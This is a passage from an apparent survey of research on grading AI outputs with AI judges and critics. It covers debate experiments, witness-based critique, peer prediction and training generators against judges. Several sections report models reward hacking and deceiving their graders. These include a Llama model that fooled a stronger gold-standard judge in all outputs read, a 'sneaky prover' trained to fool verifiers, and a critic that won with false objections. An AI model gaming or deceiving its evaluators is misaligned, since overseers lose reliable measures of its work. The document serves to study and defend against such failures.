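Here β is B's strength at answering, α is how hard A's questions usually are for other models, and δ is how much harder this question is than A's usual ones. If β = 1.5, α = 0.5 and δ = 0, B has a 73% chance of winning. If δ rises to 2, the chance falls to 27%. The fitting procedure infers each question's difficulty from which models failed it, so nobody has to label questions as easy or hard in advance.

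Since A is both author and critic, α combines its skill in both roles. Marro and colleagues considered rating criticism separately but found that the data couldn't support it. An answer may survive because the question was easy or because the critic missed an error, and the recorded outcome is the same in both cases.

### What the ratings establish

Of the 352 questions, 271 passed the first step, leaving 1,897 usable pairs. GPT-3.5 wrote only 8 valid questions, while the four strongest models wrote a valid one in every field. The models' answering ratings had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with their scores on three student mathematics contests, AIME, BRUMO and HMMT. Ratings fitted to some of the questions predicted 92% of outcomes on the others, compared with 65% for always predicting that B wins.

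These correlations are less impressive than they look because the models differed so much in ability. Four of them scored between 82% and 98% on the contests, and the other four scored between 1% and 28%. A ranking that put the strong four above the weak four, but ordered the models within each group at random, would have an average correlation of 0.76. The confidence intervals for all three contests include that value. The correlations are therefore very weak evidence that the ratings can separate models of similar ability, which is what people usually want from a new benchmark.

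The questions were also too easy for the strongest models. Marro and colleagues used GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, as a stand-in for ground truth, and it judged 97% to 99% of the four strongest models' answers correct. A test on which these models make so few errors can't rank them reliably. It also provides little evidence of how the protocol would work on questions beyond human understanding, which Marro and colleagues designed it for.

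People decided only 44 claims about answers, or about 2% of the usable pairs. They never checked a unanimous verdict, so an error that fooled all six judges would have gone unnoticed. Most successful answers didn't reach the panel, because A raised no objection in 1,201 of B's 1,226 wins (98%).

Marro and colleagues also tested whether weak models could replace the human adjudicators. Whichever of the eight models adjudicated, the ranking of answerers changed by at most one swap of neighbours, and the ranking of question writers didn't change. They conclude that adjudicating is easier than answering. The stable rankings are weak evidence for this, because reversing all 44 human decisions would have left almost 98% of the outcomes unchanged. The models' agreement with the human adjudicators on the disputed claims is better evidence. Marro and colleagues report that every model agreed consistently,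 but the sample was only a few dozen claims.

The human work took about 90 hours. The adjudicators decided 186 claims, including trial runs, or roughly half an hour per claim if the 90 hours cover them all. They could use any tool, including language models, and could skip questions outside their competence. Adjudicating one claim in advanced mathematics therefore takes much less time than checking a long proof, but it still requires skilled labour. A person who relies on a model to understand the claim is also less independent of the models under test.

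Contradictions between surviving answers to the same question give some idea of how many errors the critics missed, because at least one of the two answers must be wrong. GPT-5.4 found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs of surviving answers, or 4%. The share was 14% to 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. Marro and colleagues suggest that the protocol misses fewer errors as models improve. That may be right, but the strongest models made few errors on these questions in the first place, and two models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other.

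Marro and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. The method needs subjects in which wrong answers have witnesses, and they tested it only in mathematics. Models might learn to make errors that a limited adjudicator can't recognize. If tasks become so hard that people can't judge even a single claimed error, the method will stop working. They regard the dependence on current critics as an advantage, because an evaluator can attack the old answers again with stronger critics, which would also show how many errors the first critics missed.

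### Debates about hidden texts

In Marro and colleagues' test, the two models argue only about a specific objection. Debate experiments examine more broadly whether hearing both sides helps a judge find the truth. Most of the early ones used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with long texts. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes the standard design, in which both debaters read the text but the judge sees only the transcript of their debate. The debaters swap sides because some answers are easier to defend. A debater's win rate measures how persuasive it is, and the judge's accuracy measures how often the winning answers are true.

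Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. The first results were disappointing. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer QuALITY questions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were instances of GPT-4.

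Khan and colleagues had more success in 2024. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges who couldn't see the text, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. The second finding addresses an obvious worry about debate, that more persuasive debaters will be better at defending falsehoods.

Another 2024 study, by Kenton and colleagues, added tasks in mathematics, programming, logic and reasoning about images. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate did not consistently beat simply asking the judge for an answer in the study's tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Some of the benefit in the hidden-text experiments probably came from debaters quoting passages the judge couldn't read. An evaluator with a proof or a program usually has all of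 it and lacks only the ability to judge it, so the tasks without hidden information are a better guide to delegated measurement.

Many of these comparisons were also biased in favor of debate. The experimenters assigned the consultant an answer to defend, so in a balanced experiment the judge heard a one-sided case for the wrong answer half the time. A fairer comparison lets the consultant argue for the answer it selects as correct.

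### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares debate with one-sided argument. In the one-sided version, a strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution. In the debate version, the same model also acted as critic, said whether it agreed with the solution, and argued for that view. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, then decided whether the solution was right. The problems were 976 programming tasks from CodeContests+ and 120 abstract grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

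The table shows how much debate changed the judge's macro-F1 compared with consultancy. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for identifying right solutions and for identifying wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. The last column gives the share of reviewed transcripts, all with correct verdicts, in which the judge worked through the problem itself.

| Task | Solver and critic (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in macro-F1, points | Judge checked for itself: consultancy → debate |
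|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |

Debate helped in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The size of the gain depended partly on wording, since simpler instructions for the judge reduced the first gain from 14.0 points to 7.3. Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted, by 7 to 10 points. The share of right solutions they rejected stayed about the same. A critic may therefore partly correct the leniency that Lin and colleagues found in judges working alone.

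Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less on its own once it had a critic's opinion to summarize. These pairings also involved weaker models, so five pairings aren't enough to separate the effect of the two conditions from that of general ability.

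A wide generation–verification gap didn't predict whether criticism would help the judge. In every pairing, the strong model checked solutions more accurately than it produced them, even where its criticism didn't help. An evaluator deciding whether to add a critic should instead compare the critic's accuracy with the judge's on a sample of problems with known answers.

In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's. The judge therefore got most of its accuracy from the critic and did not improve on it. This works when the critic can take the side it considers right, as it could here. These results don't show that a weak judge could resist a critic with an incentive to mislead.

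Longer exchanges made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict after a single critique as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect on accuracy in a preliminary test with Qwen3.5-122B, and Khan and colleagues had found the same. On the programming tasks, adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap, so the benefit didn't come simply from more computing power. One independent critique seems to be enough for scoring outputs of this kind.

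### Human judges and model judges

Carro and colleagues used questions of fact and tested both people and models as judges. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the judges began with a false belief about the topic, and every judge chose a statement before and after the debate.

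Carro and colleagues found that debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy left it about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Guessing between two statements is right 50% of the time. The published percentages fit a group of 92 people, for which guessing has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 57.6% accuracy after debate is not clearly better than guessing.

Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related statement that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their test of this change gave p = 1.0, so the rise is not evidence that the benefit transfers to related topics, although they describe it that way. The best human result came from groups of judges with weighted votes, whose accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

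Model judges didn't benefit consistently from debate. When researchers hadn't tried to give the judges false beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so debate had fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to overturn.

Using more model judges didn't significantly improve accuracy either. When similar models deliberated, outnumbered judges switched from the right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. This happened even when the judges with the right answer had been more confident. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. An evaluator with only copies of one judge would probably do better to collect their votes separately than to let them deliberate.

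### Missed errors and false alarms

Critics can also help people without a debate. Elasky and colleagues cite two studies, Saunders et al. (2022) and McAleese et al. (2024), in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and in code written by models. The critics also reported problems that didn't exist. Saunders et al. found that larger models were better critics but also wrote outputs that were harder to criticize. Critics will keep up as models improve only if they get better at least as fast as the outputs get harder to criticize.

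False alarms were fairly rare in the newer experiments. In Marro and colleagues' analysis, GPT-5.4 agreed with 88% to 96% of each model's critiques. It agreed with 95% of GPT-3.5's critiques, although only 16% of GPT-3.5's own answers were right. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. However, their analysis seems to cover only objections that models raised, not errors that they missed, because the F1 scores published with these rates are almost exactly what a sample with only one kind of verdict would give. If so, 4% to 12% of the objections were false alarms by GPT-5.4's standard, and the share of errors the critics missed remains unknown. Elasky and colleagues' critics also made few false objections, and mostly erred by failing to notice that a solution was wrong.

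These critics were not trained to win arguments. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to persuade a weaker judge that solutions were wrong, its objections grew much longer in early runs, and it soon won on almost every problem. Well over half the solutions were probably right, so most of these wins must have been false alarms that the judge accepted. A limit of up to 150 words on each critique prevented this, but it left less room to explain a subtle error. Short, specific objections are easier to check, which is also why Marro and colleagues require a witness.

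Selecting persuasive critiques may also bring little benefit. Kenton and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Gould and colleagues that generated several critiques and kept the best one, as a low-compute substitute for training. Adding a critic made the judge more accurate, but selecting the best critique added little.

### Scoring judges and answers without ground truth

Without an answer key or a witness, an evaluator can still look for evidence by comparing answers with each other. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) proposes measuring how much information two responses share. Its method, TVD-MI, has a model guess whether two responses come from the same source, such as whether two summaries describe the same article. If the model says yes to 80% of pairs that do and 30% of pairs that don't, the estimate of shared information is the difference, 0.5. A vague summary would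 score low because it would fit many articles, making it hard for the model to match.

The theoretical argument is that rewriting a response can't add information about its source. If someone makes a summary longer, more flattering or more confident without rereading the article, the summary's mutual information with an honest summary of the same article can't rise. An ordinary judge might well give the altered summary a higher mark.

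*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* compares the methods by AUC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen faithful example above a randomly chosen problematic one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The information-based methods reached 0.64 to 0.77 without reference answers. When the experimenters altered responses to fool the scorers, TVD-MI stayed above 0.70, while model judges fell to 0.54 to 0.67. A method with an AUC of 0.70 still ranks three in ten of these pairs in the wrong order, so TVD-MI is better suited to comparing averages over many responses than to deciding whether one response is sound.

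*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a related idea called *peer prediction*. One model, the source, answers a question. A second model, the expert, uses that answer to predict what a third model, the target, will say. The mechanism scores the expert on the probability it gave to the target's actual answer, and rewards the source if its answer was informative. In theory, a well-informed source can help the expert predict a less informed target, since someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but a poorly informed source can't help the expert predict a well-informed target. Each model's final score is its average reward as a source.

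Both methods measure information rather than truth. If two models have learned the same false date for a battle, their answers share information and predict each other well. Models that could coordinate might also insert the same irrelevant details into their answers. These methods could help an evaluator find vague or manipulated answers, but not false beliefs that all the models share.

### Which subjects have witnesses

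Whether a wrong answer has a short witness depends on the kind of claim as well as the subject. A counterexample refutes a claim about every number or every input. But a false claim that a number with some property exists may have no short refutation, because the critic has to rule out every number. Marro and colleagues therefore list existence claims made without an example among the cases their method handles poorly.

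A bug in a program often has a good witness, because anyone can run the input that makes the program fail. But recognizing the failure requires knowing what the program should do with that input. In the ARC puzzles, a critic can point to a square where the proposed rule contradicts one of the examples. A critic can also point to a false step in a proof, but an argument with many slightly doubtful steps may have no single error to point to.

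A document can provide evidence on a question of fact if the judge trusts it. For example, a flight record could refute the claim that supersonic airliners never carried passengers. People in Carro and colleagues' experiment had to rely largely on what the debaters said, which may be one reason their final accuracy was so low.

In scientific work, the evidence a critic can point to often settles only part of the question. A critic may point out that the patients who received a drug were younger than those who didn't, and a reader can confirm that from the published ages. Deciding whether the age difference explains the result is harder and may require more data or an expert's judgement. Elasky and colleagues think critics could expose hidden assumptions in research proposals and inconsistencies in long pieces of writing, but they tested only code and puzzles. A critic can also find a contradiction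 in a poem without showing that the poem is bad. Marro and colleagues advise against using their protocol where people disagree about what counts as correct, as in creative writing or policy analysis.

A witness can also show that the answer key is wrong. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the transcripts exposed tests that didn't match the task descriptions, so a program could do what the description asked and still fail. They used these cases to build a corrected version of the benchmark.

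## Experiments that train a generator against its judge

In most of the experiments so far, the judge graded outputs from a generator that had never trained against it. Developers also use judges in reinforcement learning, where the generator produces outputs, the judge scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to win arguments against solutions that were probably right, which is one example of how this training can go wrong.

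A judge's error rates apply to a particular set of outputs. Training against that judge shifts the generator's outputs toward whatever scores well, including anything the judge overrates.

### How a rare error becomes a common one

Suppose a judge marks answers out of 10 and never gives a good answer more than 9. One output in 1,000 is bad but has a feature that makes the judge give it a 10. This hardly matters for a single output, which is unlikely to have the feature. But if someone generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, the result is bad whenever at least one of the n has the feature. The chance of that is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1% for 10 outputs, 10% for 100, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000.

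If the judge only passes or fails outputs, a bad output can't score higher than a good one, and the danger depends on how often the generator gets the right answer. When half its outputs are right and 1 in 1,000 is wrong but accepted, only about 0.2% of accepted outputs are wrong. On a harder problem, perhaps only 1 output in 10,000 is right. If 1 in 1,000 is still wrong but accepted, 10 of every 11 accepted outputs are wrong, so the judge is nearly useless on that problem.

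Training repeats this kind of selection many times. Suppose each update raises the odds of an overrated output by 10%. Starting from 1 in 1,000, such outputs make up half of all outputs after about 73 updates and 99% after about 121. If the judge makes no other mistakes, its agreement rate falls from 99.9% to 1% over those updates, even though the judge itself hasn't changed.

### Errors that a generator can learn to trigger

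Some judges make many mistakes and still train good generators. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers and concluded that the kind of error matters more than the error rate.

If errors are random, a good output receives an average reward of p and a bad one receives 1 − q. The difference is p + q − 1, the same quantity that appears in the Rogan–Gladen correction. For a judge with p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the difference is 0.5, compared with 1 for a perfect judge, so the generator should still improve, but more slowly. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved from 5% to 72% on a maths test even when the rewards were flipped on 40% of questions. With correct rewards, it reached 76%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong, so the formula doesn't guarantee that a model will improve.

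Errors that depend on something the generator can control are more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues planted such errors in a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any answer containing a certain word, the trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. With a different trigger, accuracy stalled at 64%. When the flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

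Real judges have flaws of this kind that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that the judge accepted. The other five runs used the same judge and did not collapse, so one successful run is poor evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

Judges tend to do worse on stronger generators even when nobody trains against them. Gupta and Joshi cite one judge whose true negative rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17. They point out that researchers have not directly measured how much static tests like this understate the errors that appear during training.

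Researchers have started to look for exploitable flaws in judges in advance. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed in which experimenters give a judge a known bias and watch whether the generator learns to exploit it during training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict which known flaws a generator will exploit, so that developers can screen a judge before using it.

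### A second judge kept out of training

*Reward hacking* means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. To detect it, researchers usually grade the generator with a second, stronger judge not used in training. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the second judge's scores fall, the generator is probably exploiting the training judge.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* to test whether judges that reason before scoring train a generator better than judges that score immediately. Their second judge, which they call the gold-standard judge, stood in for ground truth but was itself a language model, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b.

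1. The gold-standard judge gave answers to a wide range of requests a score from 0 to 9.
2. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce these scores. Some gave only a score. Others first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning.
3. Three small chatbots, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, trained for up to 1,200 steps to earn high scores from these smaller judges.
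4. The gold-standard judge and the training judges both graded the chatbots on 1,000 new requests.

Most generators trained with judges that gave only a score eventually earned the maximum of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from the gold-standard judge followed the usual pattern of rising at first and then collapsing. Neither a larger training judge nor a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot prevented the collapse, though the larger judge delayed it.

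With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, both sets of scores rose together. Gold-standard scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. By the usual test, these generators had improved greatly.

The researchers read roughly 100 outputs from the trained Llama model and found that it deceived the judges in all of them instead of doing what users had asked. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to warn it about this strategy, but the model still fooled it. Llama-3.1-8B is far weaker than gpt-oss-120b, so a judge can be stronger than a generator and still fail once the generator has trained for long enough. By step 1,000, the training judge had graded at least a million outputs, enough for an error that affects only 1 in 100,000 outputs to occur repeatedly.

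### Why agreement didn't predict the outcome

Before training any generators, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge agreed with the gold-standard judge on ordinary answers. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 0 means chance agreement and 100 means perfect agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold-standard judge | Generators' final gold-standard scores |
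|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | low |
| 14B, score only, with marking criteria from the gold-standard judge | 89.7 | low |
| 4B, reasoning, trained only on final scores | 85.1 | low |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only on final scores | 86.0 | low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitating the gold-standard judge | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, reasoning, imitating the gold-standard judge | 89.3 | high |

The two judges with agreement of about 86 led to opposite results, and the judge with the highest agreement led to low scores. Agreement on ordinary answers was therefore almost useless for predicting the results of training.

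Liu and colleagues interpret the last two rows as evidence that access to the gold-standard judge's reasoning makes a judge more effective. The same rows also support the explanation that a judge imitating another's reasoning may copy its weaknesses, so that whatever fools the copy also fools the original. The other judges had different weaknesses, and exploiting those did not raise the gold-standard judge's scores. This explanation is less certain for generators other than Llama, because only the Llama outputs were read closely enough to confirm deception.

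The usual test can provide evidence of reward hacking but can't rule it out. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a protocol that grades the generator with both judges every 20 steps and tracks the difference between their scores. A constant bias in either judge can't make that difference grow, so a growing difference is good evidence of reward hacking. But when both judges' scores rise together, the generator may have improved, or it may have learned to exploit an error that both judges make.

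### What this means for benchmarks graded by models

Liu and colleagues then entered the Llama model in Arena-Hard-V2, a new version of the benchmark described earlier. Its judge, GPT-4.1, compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. The requests also differed from those used in training. On creative writing, the model scored 89.6%, just behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). On a set of hard requests, it scored much lower, at 39.1%. A version trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard requests, close to o3 on both.

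Anyone who saw only these scores would conclude that an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 could write about as well as one of the best models of early 2025. The trained Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so the strategy didn't always carry over. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so the experiment doesn't show how well the deception would work on another developer's judge.

Researchers often train models on the verdicts of model judges and then report scores from benchmarks that model judges also grade. For example, *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* used model judges with access to reference answers to train Llama-3-8B, and reports that the trained model scored 73.1% on AlpacaEval and 58.7% on Arena-Hard. There is no sign that this model deceived anyone, but its scores alone can't rule that out, because model judges produced them.

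An evaluator can check whether the trained generator is exploiting the judge by having experts mark a random sample of its outputs. If a deceptive strategy appears in most outputs, reading 20 is enough to find it, but finding one that appears in only 1% takes about 300. The evaluator can then use the same marks to correct the judge's score through prediction-powered inference. Expert labels collected before training can't replace these marks, because the generator rarely produced outputs that exploit the judge at that point.

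### Breaking a score into criteria

Many developers give the judge a rubric, a list of specific criteria for each question, hoping that narrow criteria are harder to misjudge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical and scientific questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same criteria. Using models from three developers reduces the risk that a shared blind spot hides reward hacking, though the panel can also be wrong.

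Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria for which the generator had just begun to receive credit were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science.

The weak judge's random mistakes could also raise the share once real improvement ran out, but they wouldn't explain why its scores kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the generator trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

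The weak judge gave about seven times as much wrong credit as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited answers for things they hadn't said, or accepted a related idea instead of the required one. In the first kind, for example, a judge might give credit for "stop the drug and see a doctor" when the answer only tells the patient to stop the drug. Each kind made up roughly a third of the wrong credit throughout training.

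The judge gpt-oss-120b held up here, although Liu and colleagues' Llama model fooled it completely. One possible reason is that yes/no criteria leave less room for deception than a general mark out of 9. Training length may also matter, since Liu and colleagues' generators took at least 700 steps to find their strategy. Neither study varied these factors in a way that would show whether they explain the difference.

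A stronger judge also couldn't make up for an incomplete rubric. Judges who used the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong judge, while judges asked only which answer was better preferred the original, untrained model. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The strong judge had applied the rubric correctly, but most of the criteria rewarded an answer for including something, and few penalised it for adding something false.

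The researchers also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the generator write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. As the generator learns the rubric's criteria, the two probabilities move closer together. In all four main runs, this measure tracked the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training, but the only evidence that it works is agreement with a panel of models in just four runs.

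### Training the judge along with the generator

If the judge stays fixed while the generator learns, the generator can keep finding the judge's mistakes. The obvious remedy is to keep improving the judge. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) did this for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. Earlier training methods rewarded a model only for a correct final answer, but many proofs have no final answer to check.

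Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests and had a model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. The researchers then trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and predict the expert's score. The verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's prediction.

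Under this reward, a verifier that gives a flawed proof the right score gets full marks even if it has invented the flaw. To close this loophole, the researchers also had experts grade the verifier's written analyses, and used those grades to train a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The meta-verifier is therefore an adjudicator in the sense of the previous section.

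Adding the meta-verifier raised the average quality score of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the verifier's own scores less accurate. However, the meta-verifier assigned those quality scores, and the verifier had been trained to raise them. Expert grades would have been much better evidence, given what happened to Liu and colleagues' judges.

Shao and colleagues next trained a generator to write a proof and assess it honestly. Its reward was

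0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assigned score × quality of the self-assessment)

If a proof is worthless, the generator receives a reward of 0.24 for acknowledging this and explaining why, but nothing for claiming that the proof is perfect. A correct proof with a sound self-assessment receives 1. This gives the generator an incentive to find and fix its mistakes before it answers.

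### Labelling proofs that are hard to check

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labelling of new proofs:

1. The verifier analyses each proof n times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a problem, the meta-verifier checks the report m times, and the majority decides whether it is valid.
3. The researchers look at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, the proof gets that score.
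4. If no analysis reports a valid problem, the proof gets a 1.
5. Otherwise the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

For example, suppose n = 16, k = 2, and each analysis has a 20% chance of producing a confirmed report of a certain fatal flaw. The chance of at least two confirmed reports is 86%, so the proof will probably be labelled 0. There is an 11% chance of exactly one, in which case the proof goes to an expert or is discarded, and a 3% chance of none, in which case the proof is labelled perfect. A verifier that usually misses the flaw in a single analysis can therefore label the proof correctly most of the time over 16 analyses, and can learn from that label to find such flaws at the first attempt.

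The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If checks are independent and each is right with probability at least two thirds, the majority verdict of N checks is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18), or about 0.7% for 90 checks. But if the verifier doesn't recognise a certain kind of flaw, it will miss that flaw in all 90 checks. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) likewise notes that repetition makes a sound checker more reliable, but that repeated agreement doesn't prove a learned judge is sound.

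### How well the proofs held up

Shao and colleagues tested the generator on problems from past contests. For each problem, the generator wrote 64 proofs and the verifier analyzed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses. The generator then used the criticisms to revise the best proofs, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Choosing the highest-scoring of so many attempts should bring out a judge's errors, so the results are a demanding test of the verifier.

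Mathematical experts graded the winning proofs:

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two are gold-medal scores, and the model's 118 out of 120 on the Putnam beat the best human score of 90. The proofs for all 20 fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks. When the model failed to solve a problem completely, it usually identified the real gap in its own proof. These results are much better evidence than a rising score from the verifier, because the experts played no part in choosing the proofs. But the sample is small. Even if every proof that passed all 64 checks was correct, 20 out of 20 is compatible with an error rate of up to 14% among such proofs.

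Other results in the same work are weaker evidence because they rely on the verifier that DeepSeek's model was trained to satisfy. DeepSeek reports that on 91 in-house problems, its model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every branch of mathematics tested, but copies of this verifier did the grading. DeepSeek also used the verifier to measure how much the model gained from revising a proof up to seven times.

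### What anchors the loop without experts

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels completely replaced expert ones. Shao and colleagues say the two kinds of label agreed well when checked, but they give no figure.

The earlier expert labels still had some influence, because both the verifier and the meta-verifier had learned from them. The meta-verifier also has the easier task, since it only has to confirm reported errors. These are good reasons to expect the automatic labels to be fairly accurate at first, but they don't show that the labels stay accurate as the proofs change.

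The procedure's mistakes also tend to favor flawed proofs. If the verifier can't detect a proof's flaw, the proof gets a perfect label. The verifier is then trained to rate such proofs highly, and the generator is rewarded for writing more of them.

Someone outside the loop has to look for these flaws. The most useful check would be for experts to grade a random sample of the proofs labelled perfect in each round. This would take far less work than grading every proof, but each proof would take more work as the mathematics got harder. A formal proof avoids the problem if someone has translated the statement correctly, because the kernel that checks the proof doesn't learn from the generator.

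### Training solutions to be easy to check

A developer can improve the judge, but can also train the generator to write solutions that a weaker judge can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with GPT-4-family models and primary-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024).

Researchers first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew long and eventually became almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct judged these solutions less accurately than those the model wrote before the training.

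In the alternative method, one model played two roles. It was rewarded as a *helpful prover* for correct solutions that convinced a small verifier, and as a *sneaky prover* for wrong solutions that convinced it. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on solutions from both. The verifier therefore kept training on wrong solutions written to fool it, on problems with known answers, and nobody had to think of the mistakes in advance.

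Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, though no person had taken part in the training. In a pilot study that the researchers describe as flawed, people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes.

The method worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. Training was unstable when the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it stopped becoming more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict the mistakes of such a similar model. Kirchner and colleagues add that better training settings might have made the method work in both cases.

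Training the helpful prover to be easy to check made it solve fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss known as the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by letting one model solve the problem and training another to rewrite the solution to make it easier to check. Accuracy stayed the same in its experiments, but people have not yet tested whether the rewritten solutions are easier to follow.

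The helpful and sneaky provers in Kirchner and colleagues' game both depended on an answer key. Without one, nobody could have told their successes apart, so the method still needs ground truth. But training on problems with known answers might teach a verifier to recognise bad reasoning, and that skill might carry over to problems without known answers.

### Picking the right answer out of a hundred

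A judge can be useful outside training, by choosing among many answers that a generator gives to the same question. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, measured the share of questions for which the generator gave at least one right answer but the judge picked a wrong one. They call this lost accuracy the generation–verification gap, which is different from how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one.

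Llama 3.3 70B answered each question 100 times. The table gives averages over four benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. A reward model is a judge trained to output a score.

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy | Gap, points |
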